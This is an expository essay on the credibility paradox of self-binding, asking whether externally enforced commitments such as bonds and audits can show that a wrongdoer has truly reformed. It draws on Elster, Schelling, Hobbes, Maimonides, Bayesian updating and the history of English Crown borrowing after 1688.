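# The credibility paradox of self-binding by an agent that claims to have reformed

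## Binding oneself, signalling and claiming to have changed

A person, firm, government or, lately, AI system that has done wrong often claims to have changed. Because anyone can claim this, the agent may also offer to bind itself by accepting an arrangement that would prevent or penalise a relapse. The credibility paradox of self-binding concerns what such an offer can prove. Others have little reason to rely on the arrangement unless someone other than the agent enforces it, but under outside enforcement an unreformed agent has the same reasons to behave well as a reformed one.

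Suppose a bookkeeper stole from her firm and admitted it when the owner found out. She now asks to keep her job, says she is no longer a person who would steal, and offers two things as proof. She will post a bond, a sum of her own money that a lawyer will hold and pay to the firm if funds go missing again. She will also open her books to an outside accountant whom she does not choose and cannot dismiss. She is a sincere agent if her values really have changed and a feigning agent if she only says so for the benefits of being believed, but she would tell the owner the same thing in either case.

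### Ulysses and the mast

Self-binding means acting now to remove or penalise options that one would otherwise have later. The stock example comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. If he begs for release, they must "tighten and add to" his bonds. The quoted translation is the epigraph to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the paper that brought self-binding into economics.

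The ropes and the deafened crew together form a commitment device, the arrangement that binds the agent. They also provide external enforcement, meaning enforcement by someone or something the bound agent cannot call off. Ulysses can shout orders to release him, but the crew cannot hear them.

The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of imperfect rationality around this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A rational creature in full command of itself would not need the ropes, Elster argued, but someone who is weak and knows it can reach the same end indirectly. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions as a form of self-binding, collects the five conditions that Elster placed on the idea:

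1. The agent carries out one decision now in order to make it more likely that it will carry out another decision later.
2. If the early act changes the options available later, the new set must not include the whole of the old one.
3. The early act must "set up some causal process in the external world".
4. The agent must meet less resistance in carrying out the early decision than it would have met in carrying out the later one unaided.
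5. The agent must bind itself by doing something, and not merely by omitting to do something.

Purpose matters in this definition. Rothwell points out that a smoker does not bind herself by accidentally leaving her cigarettes at home, but does by refusing to buy more. The condition about resistance explains why the method helps a weak-willed agent. The bookkeeper may find it fairly easy to sign up for audits on a quiet morning, but very hard to leave the cash alone on the day her rent is due.

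For a claim of reform, though, the causal condition matters most. Elster included it to exclude what he called "decisions to decide", such as the bookkeeper's vow never to steal again. Someone who has already broken several resolutions has good grounds to expect the next one to fail, and so should bind herself through something outside herself. The money at the lawyer's office does this by setting up a causal process in the external world. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) calls Elster's kind of binding "causal commitment" and holds that a plain decision can also commit a rational agent, because it gives the agent a reason to stay on course. Even if this is right, the firm's owner can inspect the deposit but not a decision.

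Most real devices depend on other people, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted whether such devices fit Elster's condition. When a drinker hands his car keys to a friend for the evening, nothing mechanical keeps him from driving. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgement at midnight, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell replies that the drinker wanted exactly this lack of control. The reply seems right for the bookkeeper too, since an accountant whose verdict she could steer would be of no use to the owner. Waldron's example does show a drawback of relying on a human enforcer, however, which is that one has to trust the enforcer.

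In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of his second book on the subject, Elster says people bind themselves by removing options, making them more costly, delaying them, or keeping themselves ignorant that they exist. The bookkeeper, for example, could give up her authority to sign cheques, post the bond, agree to wait some days for a second signature on every transfer, or ask the owner not to tell her about the reserve account.

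In the same book Elster withdrew his earlier suggestion that periodic elections might be an electorate's way of binding itself. By 2000 he thought that constitutions may bind other people rather than their makers, and may lack the power to bind anyone. The same worry applies to a firm or government that claims to have reformed. The directors who sign the undertaking may have left by the time it becomes burdensome, and a board that wrote its own code of conduct can usually rewrite it.

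### Temptation and hidden motives

"Commitment" refers to solutions to two separate problems. One is that an agent with good intentions expects to be tempted, and the other is that observers cannot tell whether its intentions are good.

Strotz gave the problem of temptation its mathematical form. His consumer has a fixed stock to spend over a period from 0 to *T* and, standing at date *τ*, values a plan of consumption *C*(*t*) by the sum

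∫₀ᵀ *λ*(*t* − *τ*) *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*

where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming at date *t* and *λ* is a weight that depends on how far off that date is. The consumer picks the best plan today. Tomorrow *τ* has moved forward, every future date is nearer, and the weights have shifted. Will the consumer still want to follow the plan? Strotz proved that this holds in general only if *λ*(*t*) = *k*ᵗ for some constant *k*, that is, if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Only then does the relative importance of two future dates stay the same as they approach. With any other weighting, people depart from their own best plans even when nothing has surprised them. Someone who gives extra weight to the immediate present will sincerely resolve to start saving next month, and next month will resolve it again.

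On Strotz's account, a person who notices this pattern can choose only among plans that the later self will actually follow, or can "precommit", either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for the later self. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, joining the army, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months although he could have used the interest. Debt is another example, and of it he wrote, "Inability to default is the force of the precommitment." He explained that people do not bind themselves more often because the future is uncertain, and they will pay to keep options open as well as to close them.

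Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on strategy and arms control, came to the idea of commitment in the same years through bargaining. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he first had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, and then saw it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. A negotiator who visibly gives up the ability to back down leaves it to the other side to do so, much as an army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it will stand. This kind of binding is meant to change someone else's expectations, and *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) accordingly distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. Still, the other side usually knows what the negotiator wants, such as a better price, and doubts only whether he will hold out for it.

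Schelling later turned to people who bargain with themselves. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes choices about which a person's preferences at the moment of action differ from what they were beforehand: "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." He knows that he will want to watch the late film, so he asks for a hotel room without a television, and would pay extra to have the set disconnected. Another example involves other people. In an old film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterize the stump of his leg. They hold him down while it is done, and he bears them no grudge. Schelling thought that in familiar cases like this, bystanders have little trouble knowing that they should side with the self who asked for help in advance, and to whom they will have to explain themselves in the morning.

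In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students a similar-sounding question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The shipmates have good evidence, because the two versions of Ulysses speak at different times and the calm one has told them beforehand what the frantic one will say. The owner of the firm has no such evidence. He hears one sober bookkeeper speak once, and he wants to know what sort of person she has been all along while speaking.

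Strotz's formula has no bearing on this doubt, because it describes whether a person's plans stay consistent over time, whatever that person wants. A thief who discounts the future at a constant rate will follow her plans, including a plan to behave well for two years and then empty the account. She does not expect her later self to abandon the plan, so she has no reason to bind herself except to reassure the account's owner.

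The two problems also call for different care in designing the device. An agent who fears temptation, as Ulysses did, wants the device to hold, so she and the enforcer share an aim when they design it. An agent who is feigning reform would prefer a device that only looks strong, such as an audit that covers only some of the accounts, or a bond smaller than the amount she could take. If the agent drafts the terms herself, the owner should check them for weaknesses of this kind.

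Even the ethics of holding people to their word depends on assumptions about their motives. In a "Ulysses contract", one person gets another to hold her to her present intentions and ignore any later attempt to cancel the deal. *Binding the Self* (*Ethics*, 2023) argues that she has the authority to make such a contract only insofar as her will when she signs expresses the values she still holds later better than her later will does. Applying that test requires knowing her values, which are in dispute after a theft.

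A claim of reform always raises the problem of hidden motives, and often the problem of temptation too. Suppose the bookkeeper stole to cover gambling losses, now sincerely hates what she did, and does not trust herself with money. She wants the audits to protect herself from relapse. A reformed bookkeeper who felt no temptation would want them only to satisfy the owner, and one who was pretending to have reformed would also have that reason. So an eager request for supervision may come from remorse, fear of relapse or calculation, and the owner cannot tell which.

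### Constraints and signals

The bond and the audits might help the owner in two ways, as constraints and as signals. A constraint changes what an agent does whatever its values are. A locked cash box constrains honest and dishonest staff alike, though the honest staff may never notice it. A signal is an act that one kind of agent is more likely to perform than another, so it gives an observer evidence about which kind of agent performed it.

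How much the observer learns from an act depends on the probability that a sincere agent would perform it, divided by the probability that a feigning agent would. The owner should multiply his prior odds that the bookkeeper is sincere by this ratio to get his new odds. If a sincere bookkeeper and a feigning one are equally likely to offer the bond, the ratio is one, and even a moving offer should leave his odds unchanged.

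Constraint and signal can each occur without the other. If the owner orders audits for all staff, the bookkeeper is constrained, but he learns nothing about her because she didn't choose the audits. Suppose instead that she confesses to an earlier theft that nobody had noticed, and repays it. She is no more constrained than before, but a bookkeeper who was only pretending to have reformed would have had less reason to confess, so the owner has some evidence that her reform is real.

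A useful signal must therefore burden a feigning agent more than a sincere one, or appeal to it less in some other way. Being expensive is not enough. If the owner demanded a large gift to charity, it would hurt a sincere and a feigning bookkeeper about equally, and if both wanted the job equally badly, both would pay or both would walk away. A bond looks promising because a bookkeeper who means to stay honest expects her money back, while one who means to steal must expect either to lose the deposit or to give up stealing. The paradox depends on whether this difference remains when audits are good enough to catch every theft.

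Economists who model signalling call an outcome separating when sincere and feigning agents choose differently, so that others can tell them apart, and pooling when they choose alike. The outcome depends largely on the outside option, which is what the agent gets if it refuses the binding. If no other firm will hire a bookkeeper with a theft on her record, she may accept almost any terms whether she is sincere or feigning, though harsh enough terms would drive her away in either case. In mixed cases, most sincere agents accept and some feigning ones do too. Refusal is not clear proof of bad faith, since an honest bookkeeper may not have the money for the bond.

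### What the observer has to decide

The owner is assessing her character because he has decisions to make. He has to decide whether to restore trust, for instance by giving her sole control of the accounts again, and whether to relax supervision at some date and stop paying the outside accountant. He may also have to decide whether to go to the police and whether to ask a court for leniency.

These decisions need different amounts of knowledge. While the audits and the bond stay in place, he can rely on assurance, which means expecting good behaviour because of her incentives rather than her character. Her values then matter little to him, provided the accountant is competent. If he considers ending the audits, he has to predict what she will do when nobody is checking, and he can't infer that from the incentives that held her until then. Leniency is a harder decision still. If he would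 grant it because she is truly sorry, he needs evidence of remorse, and offering leniency gives a bookkeeper who is feigning remorse another reason to supply it.

The employer may mistakenly hand the accounts back to a thief, or he may needlessly pay for years to have an honest employee watched.

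## The argument that enforcement removes the evidence

Suppose the owner accepts the bookkeeper's offer, and two years of audits turn up nothing wrong. He would like to treat the clean record as evidence that she has changed. According to the credibility paradox he mostly can't, because the audits were good enough to keep a thief honest too. The argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent can cancel a commitment, observers should not rely on it.
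2. If someone else enforces the commitment effectively, sincere and feigning agents behave alike under it.
3. So an agent that offers to bind itself gives observers either nothing to rely on, or an arrangement that works whether or not its values have changed and therefore does not show that they have.

"Cancel" covers any way of getting out of a commitment without loss, including breaking one's word. Enforcement is "effective" if the enforcer detects nearly every breach and the penalty outweighs the gain.

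### Commitments that the agent can cancel

The classic case for distrusting such commitments comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of the state, because he can repeal a troublesome law whenever he likes and so was free of it all along. Hobbes thought that the same held for everyone, and that a person bound only to himself is not bound, "because he that can bind, can release".

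The legal scholar David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, retells Douglass North and Barry Weingast's history of how the English and French crowns borrowed money. In the early seventeenth century a king could repeal or ignore any law he made. Kings repudiated their debts, and the English crown once seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Lenders therefore charged kings more than they charged wealthy subjects. After England's revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and judges gained secure tenure, which let them uphold property rights against the king. Public borrowing then grew vastly while interest rates fell. On North and Weingast's account, lenders had gained confidence in the restrictions on the crown and did not need to think that kings had become more honest. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes,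 but the lenders' terms changed in the direction Hobbes's argument would predict.

Hobbes's rule has an exception. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished an unlimited power that can never permanently reduce itself from one that can. British courts have generally treated Parliament's power as the first kind, which is why Parliament could take the country into the European Union and later take it out again. The bookkeeper has the second kind of power over her savings. She can give them to the lawyer on terms she cannot change later. The lawyer then enforces her commitment, and she can no longer cancel it.

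Philosophers have since developed Hobbes's remark into a dispute about whether people can owe duties, or make promises, to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the standard argument that they can't, which Marcus Singer published in 1959. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first. Anyone who has a right can give it up, which releases the other person from the duty. Nobody can release herself from a duty. If all three claims are true, nobody has duties to herself, and a New Year's promise to oneself to spend less time on screens is only a firm intention.

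Many of Singer's critics follow Kant, who held that some duties require the right motive as well as the right act, and that nobody can waive such duties. Duties to oneself could be of this kind, but they would still not help the owner, because he cannot observe the bookkeeper's motives.

The best reply to Hobbes is that being able to get free is different from being free already. G. A. Cohen pointed out that a law which covers the sovereign does bind him until he repeals it. Connie Rosati made the same point about promises: a friend who holds your promise could let you off at any moment, but until she does, you are obliged to keep it. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, translates Hobbes's claim into the logic of permission and obligation, where it becomes

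◊◊*p* → ◊*p*

The diamond stands for "it is permissible that", so the formula means that if it is permissible to make *p* permissible, then *p* is already permissible. Muñoz gives a counterexample. You may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bike, and if she agreed, you would be free to ride it, but you may not ride it until you have asked.

This reply seems right about obligation. But Muñoz concedes that someone who can release herself is "unrestrained". For example, a sovereign who wants free sandwiches doesn't need to steal them, because he can decree that sovereigns eat for free. On Muñoz's view, a duty you can waive at will gives you no reason to comply with it, only a reason not to breach it without first waiving it.

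Others think such duties have more force. Paul Schofield compared a person who can waive her duties to herself to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, answers that even this detainee is restrained to some degree, and that releasing oneself is often harder than turning a key. Yuliya Kanygina argues in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) that a release counts only if it is autonomous. In one of her examples, a diabetic called Linda talks herself into eating cake and later feels guilty. Kanygina thinks the guilt is appropriate, because a weak-willed decision did not release Linda from her duty to look after her health.

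None of this gives the owner much comfort. By Kanygina's standard, a bookkeeper who grabs some cash on the day her rent is due has not released herself from a promise to herself to stay honest, while one who has calmly planned the theft for two years may have. The owner loses money in both cases, and he should fear the calm planner more. Besides, the bookkeeper's promise is to him, so on any view she cannot waive it. She also had a duty not to steal when she first stole from him. Hobbes was probably wrong that a person who can release herself has no obligation, but the owner needs to predict what she will do, and her obligations help him predict it only if she cares about them.

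A promise that no court would enforce may still be credible if breaking it would ruin the promisor's reputation. Other people then impose the penalty by refusing to deal with her, and she can't stop them, so this too is external enforcement. Such enforcement is often weak. North and Weingast found that the prospect of losing future loans did not always stop kings from defaulting, especially when the regime's survival was at stake. An agent already known for wrongdoing may also have less reputation to protect.

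A promise with no penalty for breaking it also fails as a signal, because a bookkeeper will make it whether she means it or just wants the job.

### Good behaviour under enforcement

Hobbes's remedy for ordinary people was an enforcer. In his account of how a state begins, they confer all their power and strength on one man or assembly. Before that happens, he wrote in *Of Civil Laws*, justice and gratitude are only "qualities that dispose men to peace and obedience". They become laws when the sovereign commands them and sets punishments for disobedience. From then on, people who lack these qualities have a reason to act as if they had them.

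Kant drew the matching distinction between acts and motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a creditor can demand his money and sue for it, but cannot demand that the debtor pay out of love. Kant's reason, as Muñoz summarizes it in a footnote, is that when coercion works, it is the motive. That claim is stronger than the paradox requires, and it isn't always true. An honest bookkeeper may leave the cash alone because it belongs to someone else, without thinking about the accountant. The audits haven't replaced her motive, but they give the owner a second explanation for her behaviour, and he can't tell which is correct.

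The rule for updating the owner's odds is known as Bayes' rule, and written out in probabilities it shows how little he learns. Write *S* for "she is sincere", *F* for "she is feigning" and *C* for "her record is clean". Then

P(*S* | *C*) = P(*C* | *S*) P(*S*) ÷ [P(*C* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*C* | *F*) P(*F*)]

Take some invented numbers. Before the audits start, the owner puts the chance that she is sincere at 0.30. A sincere bookkeeper has a 98% chance of a clean record, because honest people sometimes make mistakes that look like theft. A feigning one has a 95% chance, because a few thieves will try their luck even against good auditors. The chance that she is sincere, given a clean record, is

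(0.98 × 0.30) ÷ (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.294 ÷ 0.959 ≈ 0.307

The clean record has raised his estimate by less than one percentage point. The next table keeps the other numbers fixed and shows what happens as weaker audits lead fewer feigning bookkeepers to comply.

| Feigning bookkeepers who comply | Chance of sincerity after a clean record | Chance of sincerity after a breach | Share of all bookkeepers who commit a breach |
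|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.307 | 0.146 | 4.1% |
| 70% | 0.375 | 0.028 | 21.6% |
| 40% | 0.512 | 0.014 | 42.6% |
| 10% | 0.808 | 0.009 | 63.6% |

With weak audits, the owner could learn a good deal from a clean record, but he would probably lose money before he had one. Strict audits protect his money, but he learns almost nothing from a clean record. They can still expose a bookkeeper who is only pretending to have reformed, since a breach would cut the owner's estimate by about half, but breaches will be rare.

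He could wait longer, but if the same percentages applied afresh each year, he would need 28 clean years in a row to think her more likely sincere than not, and 98 to reach a probability of 0.9. Even these figures are optimistic, because the reckless thieves would probably give themselves away early. The remaining thieves would be patient people who comply for as long as the audits last, and further clean years would do almost nothing to distinguish them from honest staff.

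In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes doubted that people can reliably judge character from conduct. He wrote that lying and pretence so confuse the human heart that it is "legible only to him that searcheth hearts", and that people who infer others' intentions from their actions mostly go wrong, by trusting either too much or too little. Enforcement makes the inference harder still, because it gives everyone the same motive to comply.

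### Maimonides' test of complete repentance

The Jewish philosopher and jurist Maimonides described the kind of evidence that the owner lacks. His Laws of Repentance, part of a twelfth-century code of Jewish law, define complete *teshuvah*, or repentance, at the start of the second chapter. A person has the opportunity to repeat an earlier transgression and refrains because of repentance, "not out of fear or lack of strength", as translated in Sefaria's *But what is Teshuvah, Maimonides?* Maimonides' example is a man who has slept with a woman sinfully and later finds himself alone with her. He still loves her, is physically able to sin, and is in the same country as before. If he leaves without sinning, his repentance is complete.

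Each detail rules out another reason for his restraint, whether lost interest, weakness or lack of opportunity. The notes to *Teshuvah Chapter 2*, an English edition on Chabad.org, explain that in a different place something other than repentance might have held him back. They take "fear" to mean fear of other people or, on another reading, of divine punishment. Another translation, Jonathan's Little Corner's *Knowledge*, says repentance is incomplete if the person held back because "someone was watching". In Beth Israel's *Mishneh Torah Repentence* (2024), he must abstain because of his repentance "alone".

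To pass a test like this, the bookkeeper would have to be alone with the cash, as short of money as when she stole, able to take it, and confident that nobody would find out. The firm's safeguards prevent this. The bond and the audits give her something to fear, and the rule that someone else must sign every transfer leaves her unable to steal. Effective enforcement either penalises a breach or makes it impossible, and Maimonides does not count restraint that comes from either. The owner therefore cannot fully enforce her commitment and run the test at the same time. He could leave cash out and watch in secret, but if she suspected a trap, she would again have a reason to be afraid.

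If a person's situation does not meet the test's conditions, that does not count against their sincerity. Maimonides says that a man who repents only in old age, when he can no longer repeat his sins, is still a penitent, though this is not the best repentance. Likewise, working under audit does not make a reformed bookkeeper any less reformed, though it gives her no chance to show that she has changed.

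Later in the chapter, Maimonides advises penitents to keep far away from whatever led them to sin, even though facing it again would prove their repentance. A bookkeeper who feared a relapse would follow this advice by asking never to handle cash alone, but she would also give up her best opportunity to show that she had changed. An owner who held that missing evidence against her would be penalising her for being prudent.

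The notes cite the medieval commentator Meiri, who thought that abstaining in such circumstances was sufficient evidence of complete repentance. But Maimonides wrote in the next paragraph of the code that God, who knows hidden things, must testify that the penitent will never return to the sin. Human courts require less. According to the notes, they judge repentance under Jewish law by present actions and do not try to predict the future. The owner does have to predict the future, and one temptation resisted would not be enough for him. If one feigning bookkeeper in ten would also leave the money alone, perhaps because she was waiting for a larger sum, his estimate would rise to 0.808 (the last row of the table). That is far better than 0.307, but it leaves nearly one chance in five that she is feigning.

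### Three separate conclusions

Three claims about enforcement are easy to confuse: that only external enforcement makes a commitment credible, that an enforced commitment does not require sincerity, and that an enforced commitment does not reveal sincerity. These claims rest on different grounds, and one can accept some while rejecting others.

The claim that only external enforcement makes a commitment credible rests on the premise that observers should not rely on anything an agent can cancel. It also requires an assumption that is missing from the numbered argument, that only outside enforcement can stop an agent from cancelling a commitment. That assumption would be false if an agent's character could bind it, as a sense of honour is supposed to, and other people could reliably recognise that character.

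The claim that an enforced commitment does not need sincerity holds only if the enforcement is effective. Whether the agent chose the arrangement does not matter here. Rothwell argues that a commitment need not be self-imposed to be real, and the firm's money is as safe under court-ordered audits as under identical audits that the bookkeeper requested. But gaps in enforcement do matter. If the accountant checks the firm's books but a supplier bribes the bookkeeper in cash, only her honesty protects the owner. Powerful agents can often make sure that such gaps exist. David Law points out that several American constitutional doctrines let the state and federal governments avoid judicial enforcement of their own commitments. Lenders to such a government therefore still have to consider what sort of people run it.

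The premise that sincere and feigning agents behave alike under enforcement is not enough to show that an enforced commitment does not reveal sincerity. It concerns only what the bookkeeper did after the audits began. The owner also knows that she agreed to them, and if sincere bookkeepers are more willing to agree than feigning ones, her choice is evidence of sincerity even if the two clean years are not. A gap in the audits that the bookkeeper knows about makes the money less safe, but if the owner later learns that she did not exploit it, he has better evidence of her honesty than the audited accounts could provide.

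Even where the claim holds, it gives the owner no reason to think worse of her. If he put the chance that she is sincere at 0.30 before the audits and learns nothing from them, he should keep it at 0.30, and a more trusting owner who started at 0.80 should stay at 0.80. The two owners can watch the same spotless record for years and still reasonably disagree about her.

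## The view that enforcement is enough

The owner could accept this whole argument and not be troubled by it. He needs honest books, and if the bond and the audits produce them, he has what he is paying for. An enforced commitment does not require sincerity, so he loses nothing he needs if it fails to reveal sincerity. People often deal with one another on these terms. For example, a lender who takes a house as security rarely asks how the borrower feels about debt.

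Most support for this view comes from economists and political scientists trying to explain how parties with little reason to trust each other manage to do business.

### The right to be sued

Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why it is a privilege. If nobody could sue a company, few people would lend to it or sign a contract with it, because they would have no remedy if it broke its word. The right to be sued is therefore "the power to make a promise". The company may regret having it when a lawsuit arrives, but it could not have done the business without it.

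By this reasoning, enforcement gives a reformed wrongdoer a way to make her promise binding, which she otherwise lacks. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. The prisoner may be sincere, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper, who would then have a hold over him. The bookkeeper can simply leave money with a lawyer as a bond. If she is sincere, the bond gets her a job that her sincerity alone could not, because the owner cannot tell whether she is sincere.

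### Lenders to the English Crown

In the best-known historical case, which Law retells, lenders became willing to trust the English Crown with their money after 1688. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, begin with two ways a ruler can make promises believable. He can build a record of responsible behaviour, or he can be subject to rules that leave him no room to break agreements. North and Weingast had "very seldom observed the former", because sooner or later kings ran short of money. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 to get their money back.

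Just before the revolution, government debt was about £1 million, or 2 to 3% of national output. The Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at rates between 6 and 30%, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4%. By 1697, after years of war with France, the English debt was nearly £17 million, about 40% of output, and by 1720 it was more than fifty times its 1688 level. Yet the government's interest rate fell from 14% on its first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, to 6–8% by the end of that decade and 3% in the 1730s.

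Several constraints discouraged the king from defaulting on these loans. Parliament began to set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, which left the king little say over whether lenders were paid. The government's loans passed through the Bank of England, founded in 1694, and the Bank would have had to stop payments if the government had stopped paying it interest. A king who defaulted on an old loan would then have had trouble spending a new one. The king also knew that his opponents had removed two kings within living memory.

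North and Weingast give two reasons why Parliament did not cheat the lenders itself. Crown, Parliament and courts had to cooperate before anyone could profit at public expense, and the ruling party's commercial supporters wanted the courts left alone. They write of Parliament that "its motives were no more lofty than those of the Crown". Their explanation does not require anyone to have become more honest, as the enforcement view predicts.

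Other historians dispute the figures on the price of credit. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, which reuses North and Weingast's title, Sussman and Yafeh find that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that rates moved with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports another objection, that the most important reforms came in gradually before the revolution, but defends the revolution's importance on the basis of a different set of constitutional changes. The growth in the sums lent is harder to explain away than the fall in rates. Still, if lenders kept charging for risk after the constraints were in place, they may have doubted that the constraints would last.

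The lenders gained assurance, in the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's sense of the word. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) contrasts it with trust, a bias in how one judges a partner on incomplete information, as when someone gives a stranger the benefit of the doubt. In the study's survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, the Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. Yamagishi had assumed that networks of committed relations, which depend largely on assurance, matter more in Japan. If he was right, a wealthy society can rely heavily on assurance, though a survey of attitudes can't show that people in either country behaved more reliably.

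### Binding oneself and convincing others

Law distinguishes between effective and persuasive commitments. An effective commitment serves its purpose if it restrains the person who makes it, and a persuasive commitment serves its purpose if other people believe that it does. A dieter who keeps no fattening food in the house needs an effective commitment, because convincing her friends that the cupboard is empty won't help her lose weight. A borrower may need only a persuasive one, and Law points out that the borrower might prefer to look bound while remaining free.

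Law's example is the "sinking fund" that Sir Robert Walpole introduced in eighteenth-century Britain. According to Law, the fund was meant to convince the public that the government would repay the national debt, rather than to repay it. Politicians often raided the fund for other purposes, but it still helped the public finances.

The enforcement view applies only to commitments that actually bind, so an arrangement that merely persuades the owner does not protect him. A bookkeeper who is feigning reform would prefer a device that only looks strong, so the owner must judge the arrangement as carefully as he would otherwise have had to judge her. The arrangement is usually easier to judge, because he can read the terms of the bond, telephone the lawyer and choose the accountant himself, but has no comparable way to check for remorse. This seems to me the strongest argument for the view, though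 Walpole's creditors could also have inspected the fund.

### Conduct that nobody can write down or check

Enforcement covers only what the parties can specify in advance and observe afterwards. In an example of Schelling's that is close to the bookkeeper's, an employee agrees not to steal from inventory. Stock can vanish for many reasons, so the employer cannot reliably tell whether she has kept her word. He may have to treat a stated amount of missing stock as evidence of theft, or punish all the staff for what one of them did. In Schelling's terms, the bargain attaches to something the parties can observe rather than to what they care about.

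If the bookkeeper's bond pays out whenever funds go missing, she could lose her savings because a colleague stole or a supplier made a mistake. She could also harm the firm without triggering the bond, by telling a competitor what it pays for materials or by keeping quiet about an error that will lose it a customer. The owner can list and forbid some of these acts, but he can't list every way to be disloyal. This may not matter much for a clerk who enters invoices, but it matters a great deal for a finance director, whose job consists largely of decisions that no one could have written down beforehand.

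As one remedy, Schelling proposes dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones. If two people each promise to give a million dollars to charity provided the other does, whoever gives first may be cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one payment. The owner could do the same by letting the bookkeeper handle £100 alone, then £200, and stopping at the first sign of trouble. This limits his losses, but it depends on her wanting the next instalment, and that incentive runs out near the end of the series.

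### The reliability of the enforcer

Schelling also noticed that people can bargain with an enforcer. A buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house, to convince the seller that he can't go higher. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. In the same way, the bookkeeper cannot dismiss the accountant the owner has chosen, but she might share her takings with him.

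The difficulty is greater with governments, since they usually control whatever force an enforcer would need. Law argues that the settlement of 1688 moved the problem from the Crown to Parliament, which cannot bind itself either. In the United States, Congress created a Court of Claims to hear demands for money against the federal government, but no court can compel Congress to pay. John Jay, the first Chief Justice, had already observed that the federal executive would back the courts' judgments against states and citizens, but that the courts had nobody to turn to when the federal government was the defendant.

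Yet the arrangement worked. In the leading opinion of a 1962 Supreme Court case on the Court of Claims, Justice Harlan noted that Congress had refused to pay a judgment only fifteen times in seventy years, a record he thought better than that of private defendants. Contractors who relied on that record were relying on something Congress could cancel, which observers should not do according to the paradox. A defender of the enforcement view can answer that Congress was restrained by its wish to have firms keep dealing with it at ordinary prices. This is plausible, but it stretches "enforcement" to include any lasting reason for good behaviour. The view then amounts only to the claim that people may rely on an agent that has lasting reasons to behave well.

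North and Weingast offered a more precise way to avoid an endless series of enforcers, each needing another to watch them. They thought a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties have an incentive to keep the bargain after they make it. The king accepted limits partly because Parliament agreed to give him enough tax revenue to fight France, which also gave him less reason to seize his subjects' property. Such a bargain lasts only as long as each side can hurt or help the other.

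An agent may therefore become strong enough to escape enforcement. North and Weingast remark that the Crown nearly won its struggle with Parliament, and that if England had had a standing army, the king would have controlled it and the outcome would very likely have been different. The bookkeeper may gain similar power if, after ten years, she is the only person who understands the firm's accounts. If the accountant then finds a small irregularity, the owner may decide to accept the loss rather than risk losing her. He can still claim the bond from the lawyer's office, but he no longer dares to. If he had relied on enforcement alone, he would have had no reason to ask what she might do once she reached that position.

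### The price of tied hands

Binding also reduces flexibility, and agents with a lot to lose may refuse to accept that. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments almost never "tie their hands" over war by making it impossible or very damaging to back down. Schelling's work had led many scholars of international relations to believe that governments make their threats and promises credible this way. According to Reiter, governments fear that a binding promise will drag them into "the wrong war", which would do so much harm, especially in the nuclear age, that they would rather be less credible and remain free to stay out.

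Reiter finds that every alliance since 1945 has included flexible language that lets its members stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Taking this language into account, he finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty in the whole period. But an ally's record of compliance gives a government weak grounds to expect help, because the treaties required so little. An observer who thinks enforcement is enough therefore has to check what the agreement requires as well as whether the agent has kept it.

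According to Reiter, governments that want to look committed prefer to "sink costs" by spending money or effort before anyone tests the commitment. The political scientist James Fearon had advised that leaders should generally tie their hands instead, where they can. A sunk cost may impress an ally, but it leaves the government free to change its mind, so it can't ensure the reliable conduct that enforcement is supposed to produce.

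Reiter limits his claim to commitments to fight, and says the balance may differ for constitutions or criminal sentencing rules. The bookkeeper gives up far less by accepting audits than a country does by promising to join a nuclear war. Still, Reiter's argument suggests that powerful agents have the most to lose from a rigid commitment and are best placed to insist on loopholes, so enforcement may be weakest against the agents others have most reason to fear.

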